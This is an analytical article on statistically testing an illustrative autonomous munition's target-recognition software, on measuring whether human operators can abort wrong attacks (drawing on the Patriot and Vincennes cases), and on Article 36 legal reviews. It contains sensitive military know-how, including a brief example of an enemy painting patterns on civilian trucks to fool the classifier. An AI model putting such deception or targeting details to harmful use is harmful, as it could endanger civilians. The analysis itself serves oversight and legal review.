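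Testing the smaller area takes fewer trucks, but it takes fewer flights only if testers put more trucks in front of the munition than a mission would. If each test flight matched a mission, the two areas without arrivals would each take about 3,000 flights, with 8 trucks per flight for the larger area and 2 for the smaller. With 40 trucks on the range for each flight and every observation independent, the larger area would take 600 flights and the smaller one 150.

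### Trials that count for less than they seem

Suppose testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten conditions and see no errors. Together, the trials rule out an error rate above about 1 percent, but only for missions that encounter the ten conditions equally often. The 30 trials in each condition rule out only rates above about 9.5 percent. Ruling out error rates above 1 percent in every condition would take 299 error-free trials in each, or 2,990 in all.

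*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on driverless cars, calculates the overall failure rate by multiplying the rate in each kind of situation by that situation's share of actual use and adding the results. The munition's software misidentifies 8 percent of trucks carrying pipes but only about 0.2 percent of other trucks, so on a route where half the trucks carry pipes, its overall failure rate would rise from 1 percent to about 4.1 percent.

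The covering design in the test plan has a similar weakness. Its 39 flights, with 8 trucks each, would produce 312 observations, but only 8 in any one combination of conditions. If none of those 8 is an error, the test rules out only error rates above 31 percent for that combination.

Designs of this kind are better at finding faults than at measuring rates. Suppose a fault affects one truck in 1,000. Testers who observe 300 trucks in ordinary traffic have a 74 percent chance of missing it, while 300 difficult trials, each with a 2 percent chance of triggering it, would almost certainly reveal it. But Zhao and colleagues show that difficult trials can miss a fault that ordinary use would reveal if they concentrate on the wrong situations. A programme therefore needs both kinds of trial, and should estimate the weapon's error rate from trials that match the expected use or that testers have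 weighted to match it.

Trials from the same flight also tend to succeed or fail together, because the light, soil and camera are the same for every truck. Suppose the 300 trials come from 30 flights over ten trucks each, and results on the same flight have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trucks per flight and r is the correlation. Here the divisor is 2.8, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 2.8 percent.

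Each truck added to the range gives less new information than the one before. At a correlation of 0.2, a flight gives no more information than five independent trials, however many trucks it passes over. The 23,965 trials for the larger search area would then take at least 4,793 flights, rather than the 600 calculated by assuming independent observations.

Correlation between errors is hard to measure when a test produces none, because 300 correct results look the same whether or not errors would have come in clusters. Testers can estimate it from the software's scores, which vary even when every classification is right, but errors may be more or less strongly correlated than scores.

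*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives reasons to expect failures to cluster. Inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. For example, a munition that circles a lorry park at dusk might misidentify truck after truck. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. A record with no failures may mean that failures are rare, or that they come in clusters that have not yet occurred in testing. A few isolated failures would make clustering less likely.

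### Ways to reduce the number of trials

#### Sequential tests

In a sequential test, testers check the results after every trial and stop when the evidence meets a threshold they set in advance. One illustrative plan distinguishes an error rate of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, with about a 5 percent risk of rejecting a munition at the lower rate and the same risk of accepting one at the higher rate. Testers accept the munition after 326 trials without an error, or 581 with one, and reject it if a second error occurs within the first 185. A munition with a 5 percent error rate would reach its second error after 40 trials on average. The plan saves time on bad designs, but a good design needs slightly more trials than in the fixed test.

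Testers should also record how many versions of the software failed before one passed, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. Suppose engineers retrain the software ten times without improving its true failure rate of 1 percent, and each version faces a fresh test of 299 trials. The chance that at least one version passes is about 40 percent.

#### Simulation

A simulator could run 23,965 trials overnight. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each answer was correct.

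Zhao and colleagues use an invented example to show how far a simulator's results can be trusted. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road trials (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated trials (2.25 percent). The simulator fails their test, which requires 95 percent confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points. After engineers improve it, the simulator passes and runs 50,000 trials, which give a near-miss rate of 2.83 percent with a margin of about 0.15 points.

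That margin describes the simulator's own rate. Testers still know only that this rate is within 2 points of the rate on the road, and 2 points is 160 times the 0.0125 percent required for the munition. They would need many more live trials to show that a simulator meets a much tighter tolerance. When errors are very rare, a small set of live trials will usually contain none, so an inaccurate simulator that also produces none will appear to agree with it. Simulation therefore cannot replace most of the 23,965 live trials unless other evidence supports its accuracy.

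#### Evidence from earlier versions

Engineers who have tested one version thoroughly would like to count some of those trials towards the next. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a correction can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only a long period without failure gives confidence that it has not. They also calculated that if a developer's n earlier products all met their requirement, and an assessor knew nothing else, the expected probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86 percent after five successes. This is probably generous, since it assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

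Later methods count evidence from earlier versions if engineers can justify believing that the new one is no worse. This is easier to justify for a corrected line of code in the position module than for a retrained neural network, which may misclassify trucks it used to classify correctly. Other researchers have proposed fielding driverless cars in stages, so that safe operation on a small scale supports the next expansion. With a weapon, the early stages would be real attacks, so the test would put truck drivers at risk.

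#### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand, based for example on the design and earlier checks. The result can depend heavily on the exact form of that belief. Salako and Zhao use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the least favourable case consistent with them.

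Suppose the munition's rate must not exceed 0.0125 percent, and its engineers aimed for a tenth of that, 0.00125 percent. In the least favourable case, a munition that meets the engineers' goal only just meets it, and one that does not only just exceeds the required limit. After n trials without an error, the odds that the munition is acceptable are:

odds after testing = odds before testing × ((1 − 0.0000125) / (1 − 0.000125))ⁿ

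An assessor who was 90 percent sure that the engineers had met their goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95 percent, or 19 to 1, the assessor needs about 6,600 trials instead of the 23,965 that the ordinary test requires. An assessor who was only 50 percent sure needs about 26,200, more than the ordinary test. The saving depends on the initial 90 percent confidence, so the programme has to justify that figure with evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concluded that such methods can give enough confidence when requirements are not extreme, but that very low rates call for very strong prior beliefs.

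Test records also have to distinguish between kinds of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compared assessors who knew whether a failure was a false alarm or a missed danger with assessors who knew only that a failure had occurred. The less detailed records could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor used them cautiously.

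In one case, an assessor could not rule out that an acceptable system never makes one of the two kinds of error. After a single error of that kind, the assessor's conservative confidence fell to zero, and no number of later successes could restore it. If the same assessor knew only the number of failures, enough later successes could restore confidence. If the munition's log recorded only "one error", the assessor would not know whether the software had attacked a truck or missed a launcher.

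### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers have argued about these limits since the early 1990s, mostly in relation to aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies together would take 114 years to produce one expected failure.

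Butler and Finelli also rejected the obvious shortcuts, such as measuring how quickly a program improves as engineers remove its bugs and extrapolating from that. In data from an experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

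Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, joint failures should be extremely rare, but Butler and Finelli cited an experiment in which 27 versions had joint failures far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The second recognition program proposed for the munition might also fail together with the first, and checking the hoped-for joint error rate of 0.01 percent directly would take 29,956 trials without an error.

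Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993. They calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge of a system who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only even odds of running for another 1,000. They also found, in test data from a command and control system, that total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times the expected time at that point, so each improvement took proportionally more testing than the last.

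The example munition's requirement is far less strict than an aircraft's. A limit of 0.001 false identifications in a half-hour search equals 0.002 an hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as "low reliability". Testing to that level is expensive, but their argument does not show that it is impossible. If the officials instead wanted no more than one false identification in a million flights over the larger area, the munition would need about 24 million trials without an error, too many for live testing.

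#### The replies

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini described two opposing responses to their work. Some engineers concluded that probabilities are useless for design faults and lead people to deceive themselves. Others used the argument to defend certification based on good engineering practice, since nobody could demonstrate the required numbers. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both. They replied that choosing between sets of practices means asking which would lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

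Some standards combine the two approaches. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

A more practical response is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cited British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant needed other safety mechanisms to make up the difference. For the munition, a smaller search area, an exclusion zone around a freight depot and a module that blocks attacks outside the boundary all reduce what the recognition software has to achieve. These are the most dependable of the available remedies because they don't rely on an unmeasured failure rate.

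### Untested conditions and an enemy who adapts

The calculations above are valid only if the trials resemble the missions. If nobody has tested the munition over snow, n is zero for snow, and the formula cannot rule out any error rate, including 100 percent. Suppose 2 percent of the trucks the munition observes in service are in snow. Even if it never made an error anywhere else, its overall error rate could be as high as 2 percent, or 160 times the limit of 0.0125 percent. More trials without snow would not lower this upper bound.

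The mix of conditions can also change after the tests. A new depot or a detour around a bombed bridge can bring trucks of a kind that was rare when testers chose their sample. Testers can still use the old trials, but they have to reweight them to match the new mix, and very few of those trials may have included that kind of truck.

An enemy who adapts can change the probability p. Suppose one civilian truck in 100,000 happens to carry a pattern of straps and shadows that always makes the software classify it as a launcher. The munition would have a 79 percent chance of meeting no such truck in all 23,965 trials, and in ordinary traffic the pattern would hardly matter. But an enemy who discovered it could paint it on every truck in a convoy of refugees, and the munition would misidentify them all. The bound applies only to trucks sampled from traffic, so it doesn't limit the error rate on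 trucks painted to deceive the software.

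## Testing whether people can exercise the control they keep

Trials of the software measure how often it would attack the wrong object if nobody intervened. Many programmes also count on a person to catch some of those errors. The example munition's operator can watch a dive over the video link and abort it, and a stricter design could require the operator to approve each attack beforehand. Before officials treat this person as a safeguard, testers have to show that the operator has:

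- information that reveals the error, such as a picture sharp enough to distinguish a truck from a launcher;
- enough time to use the information;
- training in how the weapon fails, and permission to overrule it;
- a working means to act, so that an abort command reaches the munition and stops the attack.

An operator who lacks any one of these cannot be relied on to prevent a wrong attack.

### A time budget for one operator

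Suppose the munition alerts its operator when it starts a 20-second dive. For the first 7 seconds, the target is too small on the screen for anyone to recognise. The video takes 1 second to arrive, and the abort command takes another second to travel back. In the last 3 seconds the munition can no longer steer clear. That leaves a window of 8 seconds. Operators need 3 seconds to notice that something is wrong, 4 to understand it and 2 to act, which makes 9. The command arrives a second too late, so the veto exists only on paper. (These figures, and the others for the munition in this section, are illustrative.)

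Even if operators took less than 8 seconds on average, many of their aborts could be late. If abort times were normally distributed with an average of 7 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, 31 percent would exceed the 8-second limit. For 95 percent of aborts to arrive in time with the same standard deviation, the average would have to fall to 4.7 seconds. Testers should therefore report the share of aborts that arrive in time.

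The army can also lengthen the window. A camera that made the target recognisable 4 seconds earlier would extend it to 12 seconds. The munition could circle the target before diving, though this would give the launcher's crew time to drive away. If the munition needed approval for each attack, a slow operator would cause a missed attack instead of a wrong one. NDTV reports that the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", so future operators may have less time.

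### One operator with several munitions

An operator who needs 9 seconds to check and stop an attack can stop one wrong attack in a 12-second window. The operator has to check every dive, because nothing on the screen shows in advance which target is wrong. If two munitions start their dives together, the operator finishes with the first after 9 seconds and with the second after 18, which is 6 seconds too late. The two dives therefore have to start at least 6 seconds apart.

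If each of n munitions dives once, at a random moment in the same 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), the chance that at least two dives start too close together (less than 6 seconds apart) is 1 − (1 − 6(n − 1)/1,800)ⁿ.

| Munitions per operator | Chance of at least two dives within 6 seconds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 73% |

Real dives would probably bunch together more than this, since several munitions may find the same group of launchers at once. The army could prevent overlaps by allowing only one munition per operator to dive at a time, but some launchers would then escape.

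### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People can fail to stop a mistaken attack even when they have time to do so. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. It can fire automatically or leave the decision to its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries defended coalition forces against ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

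In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry, whose findings are summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's flight path matched the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

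The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent the coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic.

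The crew had about one minute to decide, which was enough time for a veto, but they had little information or training that would have prompted one. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms.

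US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but counted those rules among eight contributory factors.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined this case and two others. In one, a Patriot battery shot down a US fighter after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. In the other, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

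The Defense Science Board found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The 60 fire units in the field may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The example munition has the same problem when it searches for a few launchers among many trucks.

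Requiring a human decision did not prevent all of these errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, but that in some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. They attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

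By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was introducing a transponder check for every aircraft after take-off, and a Tornado cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing more data between air-defence systems and giving Patriot operators more control. It noted that more control would require new software, displays and training.

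### USS Vincennes

More operator control prevents errors only if the operators read their data correctly. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had tracked the aircraft accurately. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found from the ship's data tapes that the airliner was climbing through about 12,900 feet at 385 knots when the ship fired its missiles. Crew members had told the captain that the plane was descending and speeding up, and several later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet.

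The mistake began with an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, because an operator had not adjusted the range setting of the ship's interrogator to follow the airliner. Once the crew believed they were tracking a fighter, they interpreted later information to fit that belief. The sailor who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person's mind rejects data that do not fit the person's expectations. The officer advising the captain passed on the reports without checking the screen in front of him, and the large displays the captain used could not show altitude in real time.

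The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, but he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that the captain actually had less than a minute to decide. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged this by raising his hand.

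The reviewers disagreed about how much the misread altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have decided the captain's action, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. They were military officers judging colleagues and found nobody culpable, but their finding about the altitude rests on recordings.

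Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that a navy that favours human decisions can also make fatal errors. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the US Department of Defense investigation contradicts this. Crowe noted that Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types and that this was left to human judgment.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice, which accident reports cannot show because nobody investigates the occasions when people reject it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, identify aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures in which some or all of the distinguishing features were hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds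 for each.

In most rounds, participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and they chose at random whether the advice was correct. Participants could then change their answers, and did so in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

How often people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI and with their skill at the task. In the statistical model, the chance of changing was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right followed AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

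Much of the advice was correct, so changing an answer is not by itself a sign of bias. Among participants with low confidence in their own ability, the share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This is the most useful result for a weapons programme, because it suggests that knowing more about AI helps people tell good advice from bad. However, only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the figures for people with the strongest AI background are uncertain.

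The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a simple identification task, but the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust their system. Participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the munition's operator sees the software's classification first. The experiment is a good reason to test operators with different levels of AI experience, but it does not provide an error rate for the munition.

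### Errors and delays that people add

Supporters of greater autonomy can argue that human approval makes some weapons worse. People may reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) mentions rejecting good advice, or "algorithm aversion", as another way AI could become dangerous. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, this aversion was most likely among people who knew least about AI. On the Vincennes, the crew introduced an error that was not in the system's data.

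Delay can also lead to deaths. The Defense Science Board reported that the nine ballistic missiles Patriot batteries engaged in 2003 caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. With a slower procedure, the batteries might have failed to stop one of them.

The operator's effect on the example munition's results depends on how often the operator lets a dive at a truck continue and how often the operator aborts a dive at a real launcher. Suppose the operator aborts 70 percent of dives at trucks and 10 percent of dives at launchers, and every identification leads to a dive. In the 125 base-case flights, the software alone would attack an average of 9 launchers and 10 trucks. With the operator, the averages fall to 8.1 launchers and 3 trucks. In a district with ten times as many launchers, the operator would still prevent 7 attacks on trucks but would also prevent 9 on launchers.

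The munition's overall detection rate would fall from 90 percent to 81 percent, below its 85 percent standard. In the base case, raising the software's threshold to 0.95 and leaving out the operator would result in attacks on 7 launchers and 1 truck, so a stricter setting could spare more trucks than this operator does.

These figures weaken the case for giving every weapon a human operator by default, but they don't show that software should act alone. An operator may notice things the software cannot recognise, such as a family sheltering beside a launcher. The programme has to measure both kinds of human error before it can tell whether the operator helps.

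### Designing an operator trial

The trial should use ordinary soldiers at the real operator's station. Most dives can be simulated, but a few should be live flights with inert warheads, to check that the abort switch makes the munition turn away.

Testers mix wrong targets into the dives without telling the operators how many there are or when they will appear. Most should be objects the software has mistaken for launchers, such as trucks carrying long pipes, because a truck chosen at random would be too easy to tell from a launcher. Others should be real launchers that the munition must not attack, for example because a school bus stops beside one during the dive. The share of wrong targets should also be realistic, because an operator who sees one in every two dives will probably look harder than one who sees one in every ten.

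To measure automation bias separately, testers can show some of the same pictures without the software's classification. If operators recognise 90 percent of the trucks without the label but only 70 percent when the software labels them "launcher", the label is misleading them, and sharper video alone won't solve the problem.

As with the weapon's other tests, the programme must fix the pass marks beforehand. With 1,000 dives, 100 of them at wrong targets, the marks might be:

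| Measure | Pass mark | What it shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets that operators fail to stop in time | At most 13 of 100 | Operators stop more than 80% |
| Real launchers that operators spare by mistake | At most 38 of 900 | Overall detection stays above 85%, if the software detects 90% |

Operators who truly stop 90 percent of wrong attacks would meet the first mark about 88 percent of the time. Both marks assume independent results, but an operator may repeat the same mistake. If results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.2, five operators with 20 wrong targets each provide only as much information as 21 independent trials. To match 100 independent trials, the programme would need 36 operators with five wrong targets each.

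The operators should meet the same marks separately under each of the difficult conditions that the army expects:

- **Fatigue.** Testers compare the first hour of a shift with the last, including at night. Long quiet periods belong in the trial, because attention also lapses when little happens. Kahn and colleagues describe a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla driver was watching a film and ignored several alerts.
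- **Overload.** Operators handle radio calls and closely spaced dives while they watch for errors. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crist recommended battle simulations that measure how stress and peak overload affect crews.
- **Degraded links.** An extra second of delay in each direction cuts the 12-second window to 10, and 2 extra seconds cut it to 8, which is too short for a 9-second response. Testers should also freeze the video without warning, to find out whether operators notice that they are looking at an old picture.

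For every dive, testers record when the operator noticed the problem, what the operator decided, when the command left the station and whether it reached the munition. These records let testers distinguish misread pictures from slow decisions and lost commands. If operators fail only late in the shift, the army can shorten the shift. If they fail when two munitions dive together, it can give each operator fewer munitions. Either change needs a new trial with wrong targets that the operators have not seen.

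If no arrangement passes, the army can keep the abort switch, which may still prevent some attacks. But the army must not count the switch as a safeguard in the statement of limits, and the munition has to meet its limit on false identifications without an operator's help.

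## Reviewing whether the weapon can be used lawfully

In a legal weapon review, a state assesses whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The reviewer, usually a military or government lawyer, works from a description of the weapon, its intended use and its test results. If operators cannot stop a wrong attack in time, the army cannot count them as a precaution when its lawyers review the munition.

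### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to carry out a review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty therefore begins long before fielding and applies to weapons a state buys as well as those it designs.

A buyer cannot rely on the seller's review alone, because Article 36 requires a state to assess a weapon against the rules that apply to that state. For example, Britain and Australia have joined the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not, so US reviewers could approve a weapon that Britain would have to reject.

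The words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 matter most for autonomous weapons. A reviewer can find a munition lawful over open farmland but unlawful in a town, and approve it only for use over farmland. The article prescribes no review method and does not require a state to publish or share the result.

Only parties to the protocol have this duty, and the United States and Türkiye are not parties. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, and Directive 3000.09 requires it to review autonomous ones. Other treaties and customary law bind US forces, and an early review can catch a prohibited design before the department pays for it. In the United Nations debate of 2 September 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none.

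### The steps of a conventional review

States choose their own review methods, but the known ones follow a similar order. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland, director of operations and international law for the Australian Defence Force, describes four steps. The state first decides whether the item needs a review, then checks it against specific bans, then against general prohibitions on certain effects of weapons, and finally applies any national policy that goes further than the law.

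Whether the item needs a review depends on the state's own definition of a weapon. The example munition plainly qualifies, but targeting software on a server might not.

The reviewer needs an accurate description of the weapon, covering the warhead, the fuze, the sensors, the target list, the search area and what the munition does if it finds no target. A conventional review considers only the weapon's normal or expected use, so it will be too lenient if the description says "attacks on air-defence vehicles" but omits that many of these vehicles park in villages.

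The reviewer next checks the munition against bans on specific weapons. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, which would rule out a warhead designed to scatter plastic. A carrier missile that released a dozen small versions of the munition would probably count as a cluster munition for states that have joined the ban on those weapons. If the munition's fuze stayed live on the ground after an unsuccessful search and reacted to a person's touch, the munition would behave like an antipersonnel mine, so the reviewer also has to read the results of the self-disarming tests.

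The general rules, which apply to every weapon, forbid weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. They also forbid indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. Additional Protocol I also forbids its parties to use weapons that are intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. One small explosive warhead will not cause damage on that scale. It could set fire to ripe wheat, but the commander would consider that risk when assessing the harm from a particular attack.

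Finally, the state can add its own policy, such as a minimum distance from hospitals, and approve the weapon, with or without conditions, or reject it. The example munition would easily pass all these steps, so a reviewer who stopped here could approve it without reading any tests of its recognition software.

### What autonomy changes

A lawyer who reviews a rifle establishes only that it can be used lawfully. Commanders and soldiers answer for how they use it, including whom they shoot. As an article in the ILA Reporter points out, this division works because operators are subject to international law and can be held to account. The article argues that such a review is too narrow for autonomous weapons, and that they should be reviewed throughout their service life.

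The munition's software selects which object to attack, so no soldier applies the rule of distinction at that moment. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether people who use the munition as intended can still meet their duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The law binds these people, not the machine. The US delegate made a related point in the United Nations debate, objecting to the phrase "object of attack by" autonomous weapons in a draft. The delegate preferred "by means of" because such weapons are not persons. This distinction affects the result of a review, because every munition of this kind would fail if the munition itself had to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. If the reviewer asks instead whether a commander can do so before launch, for every attack that the limits allow, the answer depends on the search area.

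#### How often an identification must be right

Distinction is harder to assess because the reviewer has to interpret error rates. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives, but no rule states how certain they must be. The reviewer cannot judge the weapon's identifications from its false-identification rate alone, because the share that are correct also depends on how many launchers are in the area.

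The table uses the illustrative base case, in which the munition observes an average of 8 civilian trucks per flight. In the first row, the commander has no specific intelligence and the munition observes 10 listed vehicles in 125 flights. In the second, reconnaissance has found one listed vehicle in the area, and the munition has a 0.8 chance of observing it.

| Illustrative case | Correct identifications, threshold 0.80 | Correct identifications, threshold 0.95 |
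|---|---|---|
| No specific intelligence | 47% | 88% |
| One listed vehicle found in the area | 90% | 99% |

A commander who launched the munition with no specific intelligence and the lower threshold would know that most of its identifications would be trucks. It would be very hard to argue that such an identification verified the target. Recent reconnaissance would make the case much stronger, even with the same software and false-identification rate, though lawyers could still disagree about whether 90 percent is enough.

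Attackers must also take feasible precautions when they choose their means of attack. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would spare nine trucks in ten. But if one launcher is known to be in the area, the chance of identifying it on a single flight would fall from 72 to 56 percent. What is feasible depends partly on military considerations, so the reviewer cannot automatically demand the stricter setting, but the army should explain why it rejected it.

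### The functional approach

Copeland (2024), in *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the traditional approach to legal review is not enough to determine whether an autonomous weapon is legal. He proposes an additional step that examines each software function governed by the rules on targeting. This step can come before the conventional steps, or after them if an army adds AI to a weapon it already owns.

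For each function, the Lieber Institute article has the reviewer identify the rules that govern it, the standard of compliance required and the situations in which the weapon will perform it. The reviewer then obtains the technical and performance data, analyses the legal risk in each situation and determines how much human control would make the use lawful. The reviewer must also confirm who is responsible and look for problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that could create a legal risk.

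For the munition, this approach separates questions that a single verdict would combine. Distinction applies to the recognition of launchers, and the relevant data are the error rates for each kind of truck. Proportionality applies to the decision to dive at a recognised launcher. Error rates do not help with that decision because the munition does not estimate how many civilians are nearby, so the reviewer has to assign that judgment to the commander. Route planning may not raise any targeting question.

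Copeland would test the functions in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. These tests may show that a weapon can perform a function lawfully in one setting but not in another. Reviewers could use a field manual from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) for this. According to UNODA, the manual describes situations on land, at sea and in the air in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons, and includes questions to guide the legal analysis.

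The approach also spreads the review over the weapon's life. In an early stage, lawyers tell designers what the law requires. For the munition, they might warn the engineers against treating people standing around a vehicle as evidence that it is a launcher. A second stage determines whether the weapon is legal before it is used, and a third monitors its legality during service. Australia has added the functional step to its internal guide for reviewers, and in March 2024 planned to try it over the next 12 to 24 months. Copeland's article describes no completed review, so it is better evidence that the method is workable in theory than that it catches problems other reviews miss.

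#### Guidance from the Red Cross and SIPRI

The ICRC applies a stricter standard to missing evidence. In its August 2026 paper, it supported a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It saw that ban, along with requirements of predictability and reliability, as a way to put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. It also wanted testing in realistic and variable environments. On this view, a gap in testing is itself a legal problem. If nobody has flown the munition over snow, nobody can anticipate what it will attack there, so the reviewer has reason to exclude use over snow without showing that the software would fail.

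*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines what type and degree of human-machine interaction the law requires. The munition's reviewer would therefore have to ask what the commander must know before launch and what the operator must be able to do afterwards. A later SIPRI report, which UNODA describes in its programme for the March 2026 talks, treats procurement as the phase in which states specify these requirements and conduct their reviews. This is useful in practice because a lawyer who joins a programme before the contract is signed can still have the contract require the supplier's test data.

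### A conditional approval for the example munition

Suppose the army gives its reviewer the results of two sets of trials. In daylight over farmland, the munition misidentified one of 473 ordinary trucks. If the trials were independent, this rules out an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. In separate trials, the munition misidentified 8 of 100 trucks carrying pipes. The army wants approval for "operations over land". The reviewer approves a much narrower use and records the evidence for each condition.

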